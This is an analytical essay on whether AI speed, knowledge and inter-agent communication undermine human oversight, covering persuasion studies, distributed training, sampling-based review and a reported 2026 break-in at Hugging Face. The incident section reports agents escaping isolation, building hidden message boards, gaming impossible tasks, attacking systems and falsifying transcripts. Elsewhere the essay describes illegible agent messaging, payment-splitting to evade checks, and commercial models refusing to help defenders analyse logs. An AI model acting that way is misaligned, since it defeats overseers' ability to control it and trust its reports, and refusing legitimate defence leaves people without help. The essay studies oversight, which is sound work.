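All five models could search the same library, and all had presumably taken in a large part of published mathematics during training. Since only one of them solved any problems, they probably differed in how well they could use the material. This supports the critics who distinguish taking in knowledge from being able to use it. But it doesn't show that models use their knowledge worse than experts do, because experts hadn't solved these problems either.

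The score of two also depends heavily on the rules. When Epoch AI ran further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the problems at least once. These attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. Astra solved some problems more reliably than others, disproving one conjecture in all six attempts but proving another in only one of three.

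Writing a proof in Lean also adds a great deal of work. An OpenAI model had earlier settled a different Erdős problem with an 18-page proof. Other people later produced a Lean version, which ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the original proof could cite.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved a total of 17 of the 68 problems. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month. The September score therefore fairly measures what a model could do for $300 a problem, but it is a poor guide to what AI can do in mathematics when spending is not limited.

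The same models still get easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeat and every variation of a question, the average for those five fell to 85.8%.

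About three quarters of the wrong answers in that study involved visual perception, so they are weak evidence of missing knowledge, but they still matter to users. With an error rate of 3%, someone who asks four unrelated questions has about an 11% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, and may be unable to tell from the answers which one is wrong.

A knowledgeable model can also fail to understand what the user wants. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement, though he reports that most reactions he saw were also negative.

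### How often models state falsehoods

The largest count of false statements comes from the 2025 persuasion experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims that AI models had made while arguing about politics. Another AI model with web access scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and on a sample of claims its scores mostly agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. By this method, 19% of the claims were more wrong than right.

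Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones when all had gone through the same final training, but this did not always hold among commercial models. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier.

The 19% figure should not be applied to everyday use, because the researchers had told the models to win an argument, which rewards stretching the facts, and the newest model dated from the first half of 2025. But a model that has read a correct statement may still produce a false one, and its instructions affect how often this happens. When the prompt told GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

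### AI against expert persuaders

Arguing is a practical test of whether a model can use what it has absorbed, because it has to produce the right fact at the right moment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

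The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The table gives the average shift in opinion compared with the control group.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | none | 4.7 |
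| 19 professional canvassers | saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | about 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | chose the issues, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | instructions to use facts | about 13 |

No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. The coaching let debaters see what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. They then wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but the improvement in their results was small enough to be due to chance.

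The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words on average, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

The AI delivered about eight times as many words per minute of the participant's time as a debater did. At average reading speed, a participant needs about 74 seconds to read the AI's 294 words, and the next message then arrives almost at once. With a debater, the participant waits 95 seconds for a message that takes 14 seconds to read.

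At equal speed, a model that had absorbed a large part of the written record did no better than a debater who had studied ten issues for about 16 hours. Its knowledge gave it an advantage on these issues only because it could deliver so much of it so fast. But training also let the models argue about almost anything without preparing. In the 2025 experiments, AI models argued about 707 political issues. At 16 hours for every ten issues, a debater would need more than 1,100 hours to prepare for all of them. The ability to argue without preparing may be a bigger advantage than the few points of opinion the experiments measured.

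Persuasion seems to depend mostly on the facts presented. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and slowed-down AI about 12, and across human and AI persuaders, the groups that made more claims changed more minds. The 2025 experiments, which involved 76,977 people, had already suggested this. Models told to provide information were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points.

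Hinton told CBS News that AI systems will be very good at manipulating people because they will have learned from every novel and "all the books by Machiavelli". The experiments so far give this little support. In 2025, psychological techniques such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than simply telling the model to persuade, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites work by Matz and colleagues in which messages written to suit a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. It also cites experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI persuaded voters mainly with relevant facts and evidence.

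The factual claims that make AI persuasive needn't be true. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were wrong. Deliberate lying doesn't seem to help. When the researchers told a Llama model in 2025 to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making as many claims as possible. This is a bigger problem for anyone who has to approve an AI system's recommendation than a talent for manipulation would be, because a conscientious reviewer would ask for exactly this kind of long, detailed argument.

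In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared for both. All the conversations took place in text between strangers, and the participants were paid, so a canvasser on the doorstep or a trusted colleague might do better against an AI. But the conversations lasted a median of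 14 minutes, which is a mild test compared with consulting the same model every day at work, and nobody has yet measured the cumulative effect of repeated conversations.

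## Communication: how AI systems share what they learn

Premise 3 is that AI systems share knowledge more efficiently than people. When a debater in the persuasion experiments found a better argument, the other debaters had to hear or read it and practise it before they could use it. During training, copies of a model can instead share what they learn by merging the changes to their weights. Once the copies are deployed to customers, they stop merging these changes and mostly send one another text.

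### How copies merge what they learn

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on a million documents using four groups of chips. It loads an identical copy of the model onto each group and gives each copy a different quarter of the documents. Each copy processes a batch and calculates how its weights should change to predict that text better. The copies send these changes to one another and average them, weight by weight. Every copy then applies the average, so all four remain identical, and the process repeats with the next batch.

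In symbols, one round is

d_r = w_r − w

w_new = w + α × (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_R) / R

All R copies start with the same weights, w. After copy r has read its batch, its weights are w_r, and d_r is the change from w. All the copies end up with the weights w_new. The developer chooses the step size α. If α is 1, every copy adopts the average in full.

If a weight starts at 0.50 and four copies of a model propose changes of +0.04, +0.02, −0.01 and +0.03, the average is +0.02 and the weight becomes 0.52 in every copy. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton calling this procedure "very democratic". Averaging also dilutes rare discoveries. If only one copy in a thousand has read about an event, and the others propose no change in response to it, the event moves the shared weights by only a thousandth of what that copy proposed.

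Developers usually merge the copies after every training step, so the copies differ only briefly and could equally be described as one model spread over many chips. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication) is closer to Hinton's picture of separate learners, because each copy trains alone for many steps before it merges with the others. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, in which consumer devices train a shared model without handing over their owners' data.

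### Thirteen thousand years of talking

Hinton often compares how much information copies of a model exchange with how much people do. If a model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, sharing a change to every weight in one merge means sending 1.6 × 10^13 bits. At the 39 bits a second that Zheng and Meister list for speech, a speaker would need about 13,000 years to send that much. *Professional or Amateur?* gives a similar rate of 35 to 40 bits a second across languages, because languages with faster syllables tend to carry less information in each one. In the interview, Hinton puts the exchange at "of the order of a trillion bits", which would take a speaker about 800 years.

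These numbers overstate the gap, because most of the bits contain no new information. The change in a copy's weights depends almost entirely on the weights it started from, which all the other copies already have, and on the text it has just read. So the change can't contain much more new information than the text does.

A change to a model's weights can take up far more data than the text the model read. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 512 million weights as eight copies. Each copy read about 524,000 tokens per step, or about 2 million bits (a quarter of a megabyte) at 3.75 bits per token. The uncompressed change to the weights took up 1.02 gigabytes, about 4,000 times as much.

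Their own method, SparseLoCo, removes most of this excess. Each copy takes 15 steps alone, then sends only the largest changes, roughly 3% of the total, each rounded to 2 bits. Each copy also records what it left out and adds most of that to its next message. The table compares the methods on the same 10 billion tokens of text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better, and the total is the message size multiplied by the number of merges.

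| Method | Merges | Size of each message | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging after every step | 2,445 | 1.02 GB | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, about 3% of changes | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, under 1% of changes | 163 | 5 MB | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

When SparseLoCo sent only 3% of the changes, it transmitted about 890 times less data than merging after every step, and the resulting model was almost as good. If the same compression worked on a model with a trillion weights, Hinton's speaker would need about 220 years for each message instead of 13,000 years. But Sarfi and colleagues tested no model larger than 2 billion weights.

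Developers compress the changes to train across data centres with slower connections between them. *DiLoCoX* (2025), for example, limited the connection between machines to 1 gigabit a second in its experiments and compressed the traffic by factors of 500 and 1,000. At that speed, sending one uncompressed message for a trillion-weight model would take 4.4 hours, and sending 2,445 would take about 15 months.

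Reducing the traffic between machines during training can make the model worse. In a two-machine test reported in *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), merging every 512 steps instead of every 128 cut DiLoCo's traffic from 94 gigabytes to 24. It also raised the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, from 35.4 to 36.4. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that traffic has been cut by a factor of up to 500 for models with up to 10 billion weights, but notes that researchers have mostly compared how well such models predict text and have rarely tested them on practical tasks afterwards.

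Hinton is right that copies have an advantage people lack, but the reading they avoid is a better measure of it than the bits they send. The copies could exchange the text itself, which is smaller than even the compressed changes, but each would then have to process all of it. Similarly, anyone can email a 75,000-word book in a second, but the recipient needs more than five hours to read it. A copy that applies the averaged change benefits from text it never processed. In Sarfi and colleagues' experiment, each copy read only an eighth of the 10 billion tokens and ended up with weights shaped by all of them.

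### What weight sharing can't do

Averaging works because a given weight has the same role in every copy. This isn't true of two models that different companies trained separately, even if they have the same number of weights, and averaging them would normally produce nonsense. Copies of one model can also diverge if they train separately for too long. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* describes this as a tradeoff in DiLoCo, where merging less often reduces communication but makes the copies harder to combine well.

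Weight sharing also happens during training. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so its instances have no weight changes to average. Suppose one instance of an AI purchasing agent enters accented letters in a supplier's order form and the form rejects them. Another instance will make the same mistake later unless the first has left a note where the second will find it.

A developer can collect discoveries made by instances of a model and train a new version on them. Every instance that switches to the new weights then has whatever the training taught. New weights can spread a skill that nobody has managed to write down as a program, whereas a programmer had to write each conventional software update. Critics who call this old are right about the copying, since software companies have long sent updates to millions of computers overnight.

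Between updates, agents exchange text and files. During the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board, according to METR. By the earlier estimate, an agent that writes 100 tokens a second sends about 375 bits a second, roughly ten times as much as a person speaking. That advantage is useful, especially when a thousand other agents can read the same message at once, but it is tiny compared with the ratio in Hinton's example.

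An instance of a model can also give another instance of the same model its entire context, including every document it has read and every step it has tried, so that the second can continue from there. A nurse at the end of a shift, by contrast, has to leave most of what she noticed out of the handover. However, the second instance still has to process the whole record, which has to fit in its context.

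### Messages that nobody can read

Text is a slow way for two models to communicate because the sender has to write it one token at a time. Text can also be ambiguous. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) tested a way for models to communicate without text.

When a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token and stores them temporarily in a cache. The numbers represent what the token means in context, so "bank" gets different numbers in a text about rivers than in one about loans. The model uses the cache to generate each new token.

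Fu and colleagues tested whether a cache can hold more than the words themselves. They had a model read some worked examples and then a question, and deleted the examples' part of the cache, leaving only the question's part. The model answered 62.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 58.4% when it had never seen the examples, so the question's part of the cache evidently held some information from the examples.

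In the main experiments, two models read the same question. A small additional network, trained for that pair of models, converted the sender's cache into a form the receiver could use and merged it with the receiver's own cache. The receiver then wrote the answer. Its accuracy was 3.1 to 5.4% higher on average than when it read an analysis written by the sender, and the process was 2.5 times faster. With one pair of very small models, the sender's written analysis used 80 tokens and the whole exchange took 1.6 seconds. Passing the cache used no written tokens and took 0.45 seconds.

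The tests used short multiple-choice questions and models with at most 14 billion weights. They also involved a single transfer in one direction, so they don't show that a large group of agents could work together this way for days. Still, the method worked between models from different companies, where weight sharing cannot, and it didn't change either model's weights.

A supervisor who wants to know why the receiver gave a bad answer can read the sender's 80-token analysis and perhaps find the mistake there. If the sender passes on its cache instead, there is no analysis to read. Researchers could train another program to translate the cache into English, but they would need a way to know that the translation was complete.

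Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, list communication between agents that "drifts beyond human legibility" among the failures that concern safety researchers. Companies would have a commercial reason to accept such communication if the time savings held up for large models. Agents currently write to one another in ordinary language, which helps people supervise them, but that could change if engineers build the systems differently.

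### Whether more communication helps

Even readable messages take time and money, and a group of agents can use a lot of both communicating. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In the first kind, the agents worked separately and a program simply joined their results. In the second, a coordinating agent divided the work and checked the results. In the third, the agents debated one another, and the fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents. Single agents and teams had the same tools and the same total token budget.

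Teams did best on financial analysis. A single agent succeeded on 34.9% of these tasks and a team with a coordinator on 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could read the news while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and none had to wait for the others.

On planning tasks in the computer game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. The single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, the best team 34.6% and the separate agents 17.0%, so the teams' success rates were 39 to 70% lower than the single agent's. To build a stone wall, for instance, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the third agent could have seen both immediately. The discussion used up tokens that the agents needed for the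 work.

Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, using a team had practically no effect (−0.3%). Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could already do more than about 45% of the tasks. This would make large groups of agents less useful over time, since single agents keep improving.

Kim and colleagues also report that teams of separate agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and teams with a coordinator by a factor of 4.4. These figures, estimated from the agents' working records, measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how often teams fail. Across all the tasks, teams of separate agents failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often.

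These results depend heavily on the fixed budget. Each attempt had about 4,800 tokens on average, divided among the whole team, while a company with an important job can give every agent a large budget of its own. The models were also from 2025, and the teams had at most nine members. The 64 instances that converted Bun to Rust a few months later got much further, but their job was unusually easy to divide and check. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that on app-building tasks, agents used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, and used more in larger teams as coordination took up more of the work. This finding is about token use and doesn't mean that a ninth agent made the apps worse.

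More communication doesn't automatically make a group of agents more capable. It helps most when the parts of a job are independent, which is also when the agents need to communicate least. But Kim and colleagues found one clear benefit of messages on other kinds of work. Teams whose agents checked one another's results made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while agents working separately made slightly more.

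### Copies share their mistakes

A check is less useful if the checker makes the same mistakes as the worker. If three reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, one fault in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same faults, one in ten gets past them, the same as with a single reviewer.

Relying on identical copies of a model to check each other is risky, because if training has taught the model something false, every copy will have learned it. A copy may still catch a mistake that another made by chance, since models choose their words partly at random.

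Even different models tend to make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong in a test of more than 12,000. Each question had nine wrong options, yet all 37 models chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 of the 37 did so on six others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models were especially likely to agree when they were both wrong. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

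Taking the majority answer from several models can be less accurate than using the best one alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but a majority vote doesn't show which one.

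Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the problem, because they often include a tempting wrong option that a room full of students might choose too. The three results still show that buying models from several companies gives less protection than you would expect from the number of models. But none of them includes a comparison with a group of people, so they don't show that AI systems are more alike than, say, lawyers who went to the same university.

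Models can also pick up traits from one another in ways that are hard to see. In 2025 experiments on what they called subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model only on the answers that contained nothing but numbers, so a person reading the training data would have found nothing about cats. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it was more likely to say cats.

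This matters for premise 3 because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. If traits can pass through lists of numbers, a developer could spread an unwanted trait that no reviewer could spot.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiments and found that the effect was fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a common, inexpensive method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, but disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. After one round of training, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same prompt as in training, compared with 8.9% before training. Without the prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%.

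These results make it much less likely that hidden traits routinely pass from model to model. But they don't rule it out, since companies use LoRA and may well keep the same system prompt in training and use. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their explanation applies there.

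Premise 3 is therefore true of training, where a copy of a model can benefit from text it has not processed itself. This helps explain how a finished model can hold so much knowledge, but deployed agents do not share what they learn in this way. They rely mainly on messages, which are faster than speech and, for now, usually in a language people can read. The closest they come to shared learning is when the developer replaces the weights behind every instance, which can spread a correction or a new fault to all of them at once.

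## What these advantages do to human oversight

Premise 4 is that people cannot oversee AI systems with current methods because these systems work faster, know more and share what they learn. Critics reply that people already supervise many machines that outpace them. A printing press produces pages far faster than anyone can read them, and the printer controls it by checking a sheet now and then. Spot checks work there because the sheets are nearly identical and a spoiled one costs little. But an agent may do something different at every step, and some steps can be expensive. Whether people can oversee it depends on when they check, what they can see, and whether they can still undo what it did.

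### Before, during and after

Suppose a company uses AI agents to pay its suppliers. A clerk could approve each payment before it goes out. This prevents any mistake the clerk can recognise, but it limits the agents to the clerk's pace.

The clerk could instead watch the payments on a screen and stop the agents when something looks wrong. The agents then run at full speed, and the clerk has to notice a problem, understand it and act before the money is gone. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) argues that autonomous systems operate faster than people can react, which makes direct supervision impossible. This is true of a payment that takes a second, but a fraud that agents carry out over two weeks leaves plenty of time to react if someone recognises it.

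An accountant could instead review the payments at the end of the month. The accountant would have time to spot patterns that aren't visible in any single payment, such as a supplier who is paid twice every time. But this review can't prevent a bad payment. It helps only if the company can recover the money or correct the agents before they do the same thing again. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory had such a review, but six months too late.

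Companies and governments often ask for a "human in the loop", which can mean that a person approves payments or only monitors them. Liu and Xu would match the degree of control to the risk. They would let AI do routine work such as data entry on its own, have people supervise it in content moderation, and leave the final decision to a person when AI helps control a surgical robot. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find the Act's approach ill-suited to systems built to work largely without people.

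### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

The clerk has the power to intervene if pressing "stop" stops the payment. Access to the relevant facts means knowing that a supplier's bank details changed yesterday and understanding why that is suspicious. Self-control is the ability to act on one's own judgement, for instance by reading the 300th payment of the day as carefully as the first. The clerk's intentions fit the role if the clerk wants to catch mistakes, which a bonus for every payment processed would discourage.

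AI's speed mainly weakens people's power to intervene. The stop button still works, but they have less time to press it before it is too late to help. Speed also strains their self-control, because faster agents give the same person more decisions to make.

A model's broad knowledge makes it harder for human reviewers to establish the facts. A reviewer may have every document and still be unable to judge an argument from an unfamiliar field, and the persuasion experiments suggest that a reviewer's sense that something is wrong may be unreliable. The problem is smaller in work that depends on local knowledge the model lacks.

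Communication between agents reduces both overseers' access to what agents are doing and their power to stop it. Suppose one agent finds that nobody checks payments under €500 and passes this on to the others, and they all start splitting large payments into small ones. Each agent's log would contain only small payments, so someone would have to compare many logs or read the agents' messages to detect the splitting. Switching off the first agent wouldn't stop it, because the others would already have the information.

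Employers directly affect an overseer's intentions when they set output targets. None of the three advantages does, but the faster an agent works, the more it costs to keep it waiting, so speed gives employers a reason to prefer an overseer who approves quickly.

### One reviewer or seventeen

Checking every consequential action that AI agents take can require a large staff. Suppose a company runs 50 agents, and each takes 20 such actions an hour, such as making a payment or changing a customer's contract. If checking one action takes a minute, checking each hour's 1,000 actions takes almost 17 hours of work, so the company needs 17 reviewers at a time. If the agents run day and night and each reviewer works 40 hours a week, it needs about 70 reviewers in total.

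Suppose a company runs 50 AI agents that can each take 20 actions an hour. If one clerk had to approve every action and could handle 60 an hour, each agent would average only 1.2 actions an hour, and the company would lose 94% of the agents' capacity.

The company will probably check a random sample instead. If it checks a share q of the actions, and the same kind of bad action occurs n times, the chance of catching it at least once is

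1 − (1 − q)^n

If a company reviews a random 5% of an AI's actions, it will miss any single bad action 95% of the time. The AI has to take 14 bad actions before the company has an even chance of catching one.

| Share of actions checked | Reviewers needed at a time | Chance of missing a single bad action | Occurrences before an even chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 | 0% | 1 |
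| 50% | 9 | 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 4 | 80% | 4 |
| 5% | 1 | 95% | 14 |
| 1% | 1, for ten minutes an hour | 99% | 69 |

Checking a sample of an AI agent's actions is good enough for catching common faults. If one action in ten were bad, a reviewer who checked 50 in an hour would find about five bad ones, and the company would soon know that something was wrong with its agents. But sampling is nearly useless against a rare action that does great damage the first time.

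Seventeen reviewers may be a reasonable number. If the 50 agents do the work of 200 people, the company can pay for full review and still save a lot of money. But the number of reviewers needed grows with the number and speed of the agents. If the agents worked ten times as fast and the reviewers no faster, the company would need 167 reviewers. The estimate also assumes that each review takes a minute. That may be enough for an invoice, but nobody can check a 40-page contract in that time.

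The table also assumes that reviewers catch every bad action they look at, which becomes less plausible the longer they have been reviewing.

### Why the overseer gets worse at it

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. As an automated system takes over more of a job, its operators lose the skills and situational awareness they need to step in. Someone who runs a chemical plant by hand gets daily practice. Once the plant runs itself, the same person has little to do for months and must then take over in an emergency, out of practice, after the machine has failed.

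*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the same thing is happening to people who supervise AI agents, and sums it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent typically asks its user for permission repeatedly, and after enough requests the user stops reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. The user is also trying to get a job done, and someone who wants a program finished by five o'clock is a poor choice to decide whether the agent should slow down.

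Several well-known mental habits make this worse. People tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and are more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers trusted an agent's plan to describe accurately what it would do, and assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and are usually harmless, but an overseer is needed for the cases in which they do harm.

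Poor oversight may also affect how models are trained. Developers often use people's approval as evidence that a model has done well, and train on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even harder. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a potential failure and don't claim to have observed all of it in a working system.

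It is plausible that months of overseeing AI agents make people worse at it, and this fits what happened with earlier machines. The evidence is strong for automation in general, where research goes back decades, but thinner for AI agents. Much of the evidence on agents consists of programmers' own reports that supervising them is dull and hard to concentrate on, and of research on people who use AI for their own work. One early result is that people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity, but writing an essay with help is a different activity from watching an agent handle payments. These findings don't directly measure whether people get worse at overseeing agents over time.

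Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons why people may not learn how far to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines. The first is that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent acts in several steps that the user has to follow as they happen. The second is that agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. The first reason seems stronger, since people have adapted to many fast-changing technologies. A user who approves an action without following it, however, gets little feedback to learn from, because most careless approvals turn out fine.

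Among other remedies, they propose that overseers write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's, take enforced breaks, swap tasks, and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Employers could make sure that the people who oversee an agent don't profit from its output. They could also plant known errors in the agent's work to see how many the overseers catch.

This last remedy would give the company a better estimate for the 50 agents. Suppose the company plants 20 errors among the actions its reviewer sees, and the reviewer catches 14, or 70%. If the reviewer sees 5% of all actions, the chance of catching a given bad action is then 3.5% instead of 5%, and the action has to occur 20 times, not 14, before the company has an even chance of catching it. But planted errors are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues concede, and an employer could use the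 results to decide whom to dismiss.

All of this takes time away from the work the agents were supposed to speed up. Early evidence also suggests that people like AI systems less when the systems are designed to prevent overreliance, so a company that sells agents has little commercial reason to design them that way.

### What people noticed before the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face makes it possible to compare what the agents did with what their supervisors knew at the time. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the models ran with reduced safeguards, got around the controls separating them from the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

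The behaviour first appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the break-in, CyberScoop reports. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed that other agents had reached the internet without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents that were using a message board to move through the network. The people on call decided they didn't need to stop the test.

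OpenAI also rebuilt the service that the agents had been using and wiped their message board. The agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body set up by the UN General Assembly, reported this in a brief published on 21 September. According to the summary of the brief in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

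On 8 July OpenAI launched a new series of tests with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. That evening one agent set up what became their main message board, and more than 50 others joined within hours. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. On Saturday 11 July, this search turned into an attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined.

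Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion. When its security team asked commercial AI models to help analyse the records, the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team then ran a freely available Chinese model on its own computers and reconstructed about 17,600 events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. But many of the agents had stopped early on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish, so it is unclear how much the defenders contributed to ending the attack.

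On 16 July Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it, but it did not know whose they were. OpenAI got in touch the same day, apparently unaware of its own part in the attack. On 19 July OpenAI found that agents had attacked one of its internal services and began to investigate. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials found in the investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were dealing with the same incident.

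Accounts differ on when OpenAI first knew about the activity. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury write in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (2026) that the company did not detect it until mid-July. Staff had looked into the alert of 27 June, so this may be right if "detect" means recognising the activity for what it was, but not if it means seeing any sign of it.

### Fast agents, slow follow-up

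Speed and communication explain much of the damage. By Willison's timeline, the agents gained administrator access across several groups of Hugging Face's computers in under 13 hours. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that the agents did in hours what would have taken a skilled person weeks. The agents also achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. According to METR, some put their own task at risk by running experiments to get information for the others.

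Communication also made the incident hard to investigate. One person spending a minute on each item would need about 29 working weeks to read 70,000 messages and files. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined. The falsified parts were small, but a later review depends on an accurate record.

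However, speed doesn't explain why the agents were still running in July. The attack came about six weeks after the first sighting in late May and exactly two weeks after the alert, so nobody had to react at machine speed. The staff on call could have stopped the test on 27 June but decided not to. Of the four conditions for oversight, they had the power to intervene but seem to have lacked an understanding of the facts in front of them. Axios quotes OpenAI's admission that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

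Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control (whether anyone can monitor and stop a system) from institutional control (whether particular people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it). OpenAI had a good deal of technical control in June. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company knowingly tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has ruled on the allegations, but one may have to decide whether OpenAI's institutional control was good enough.

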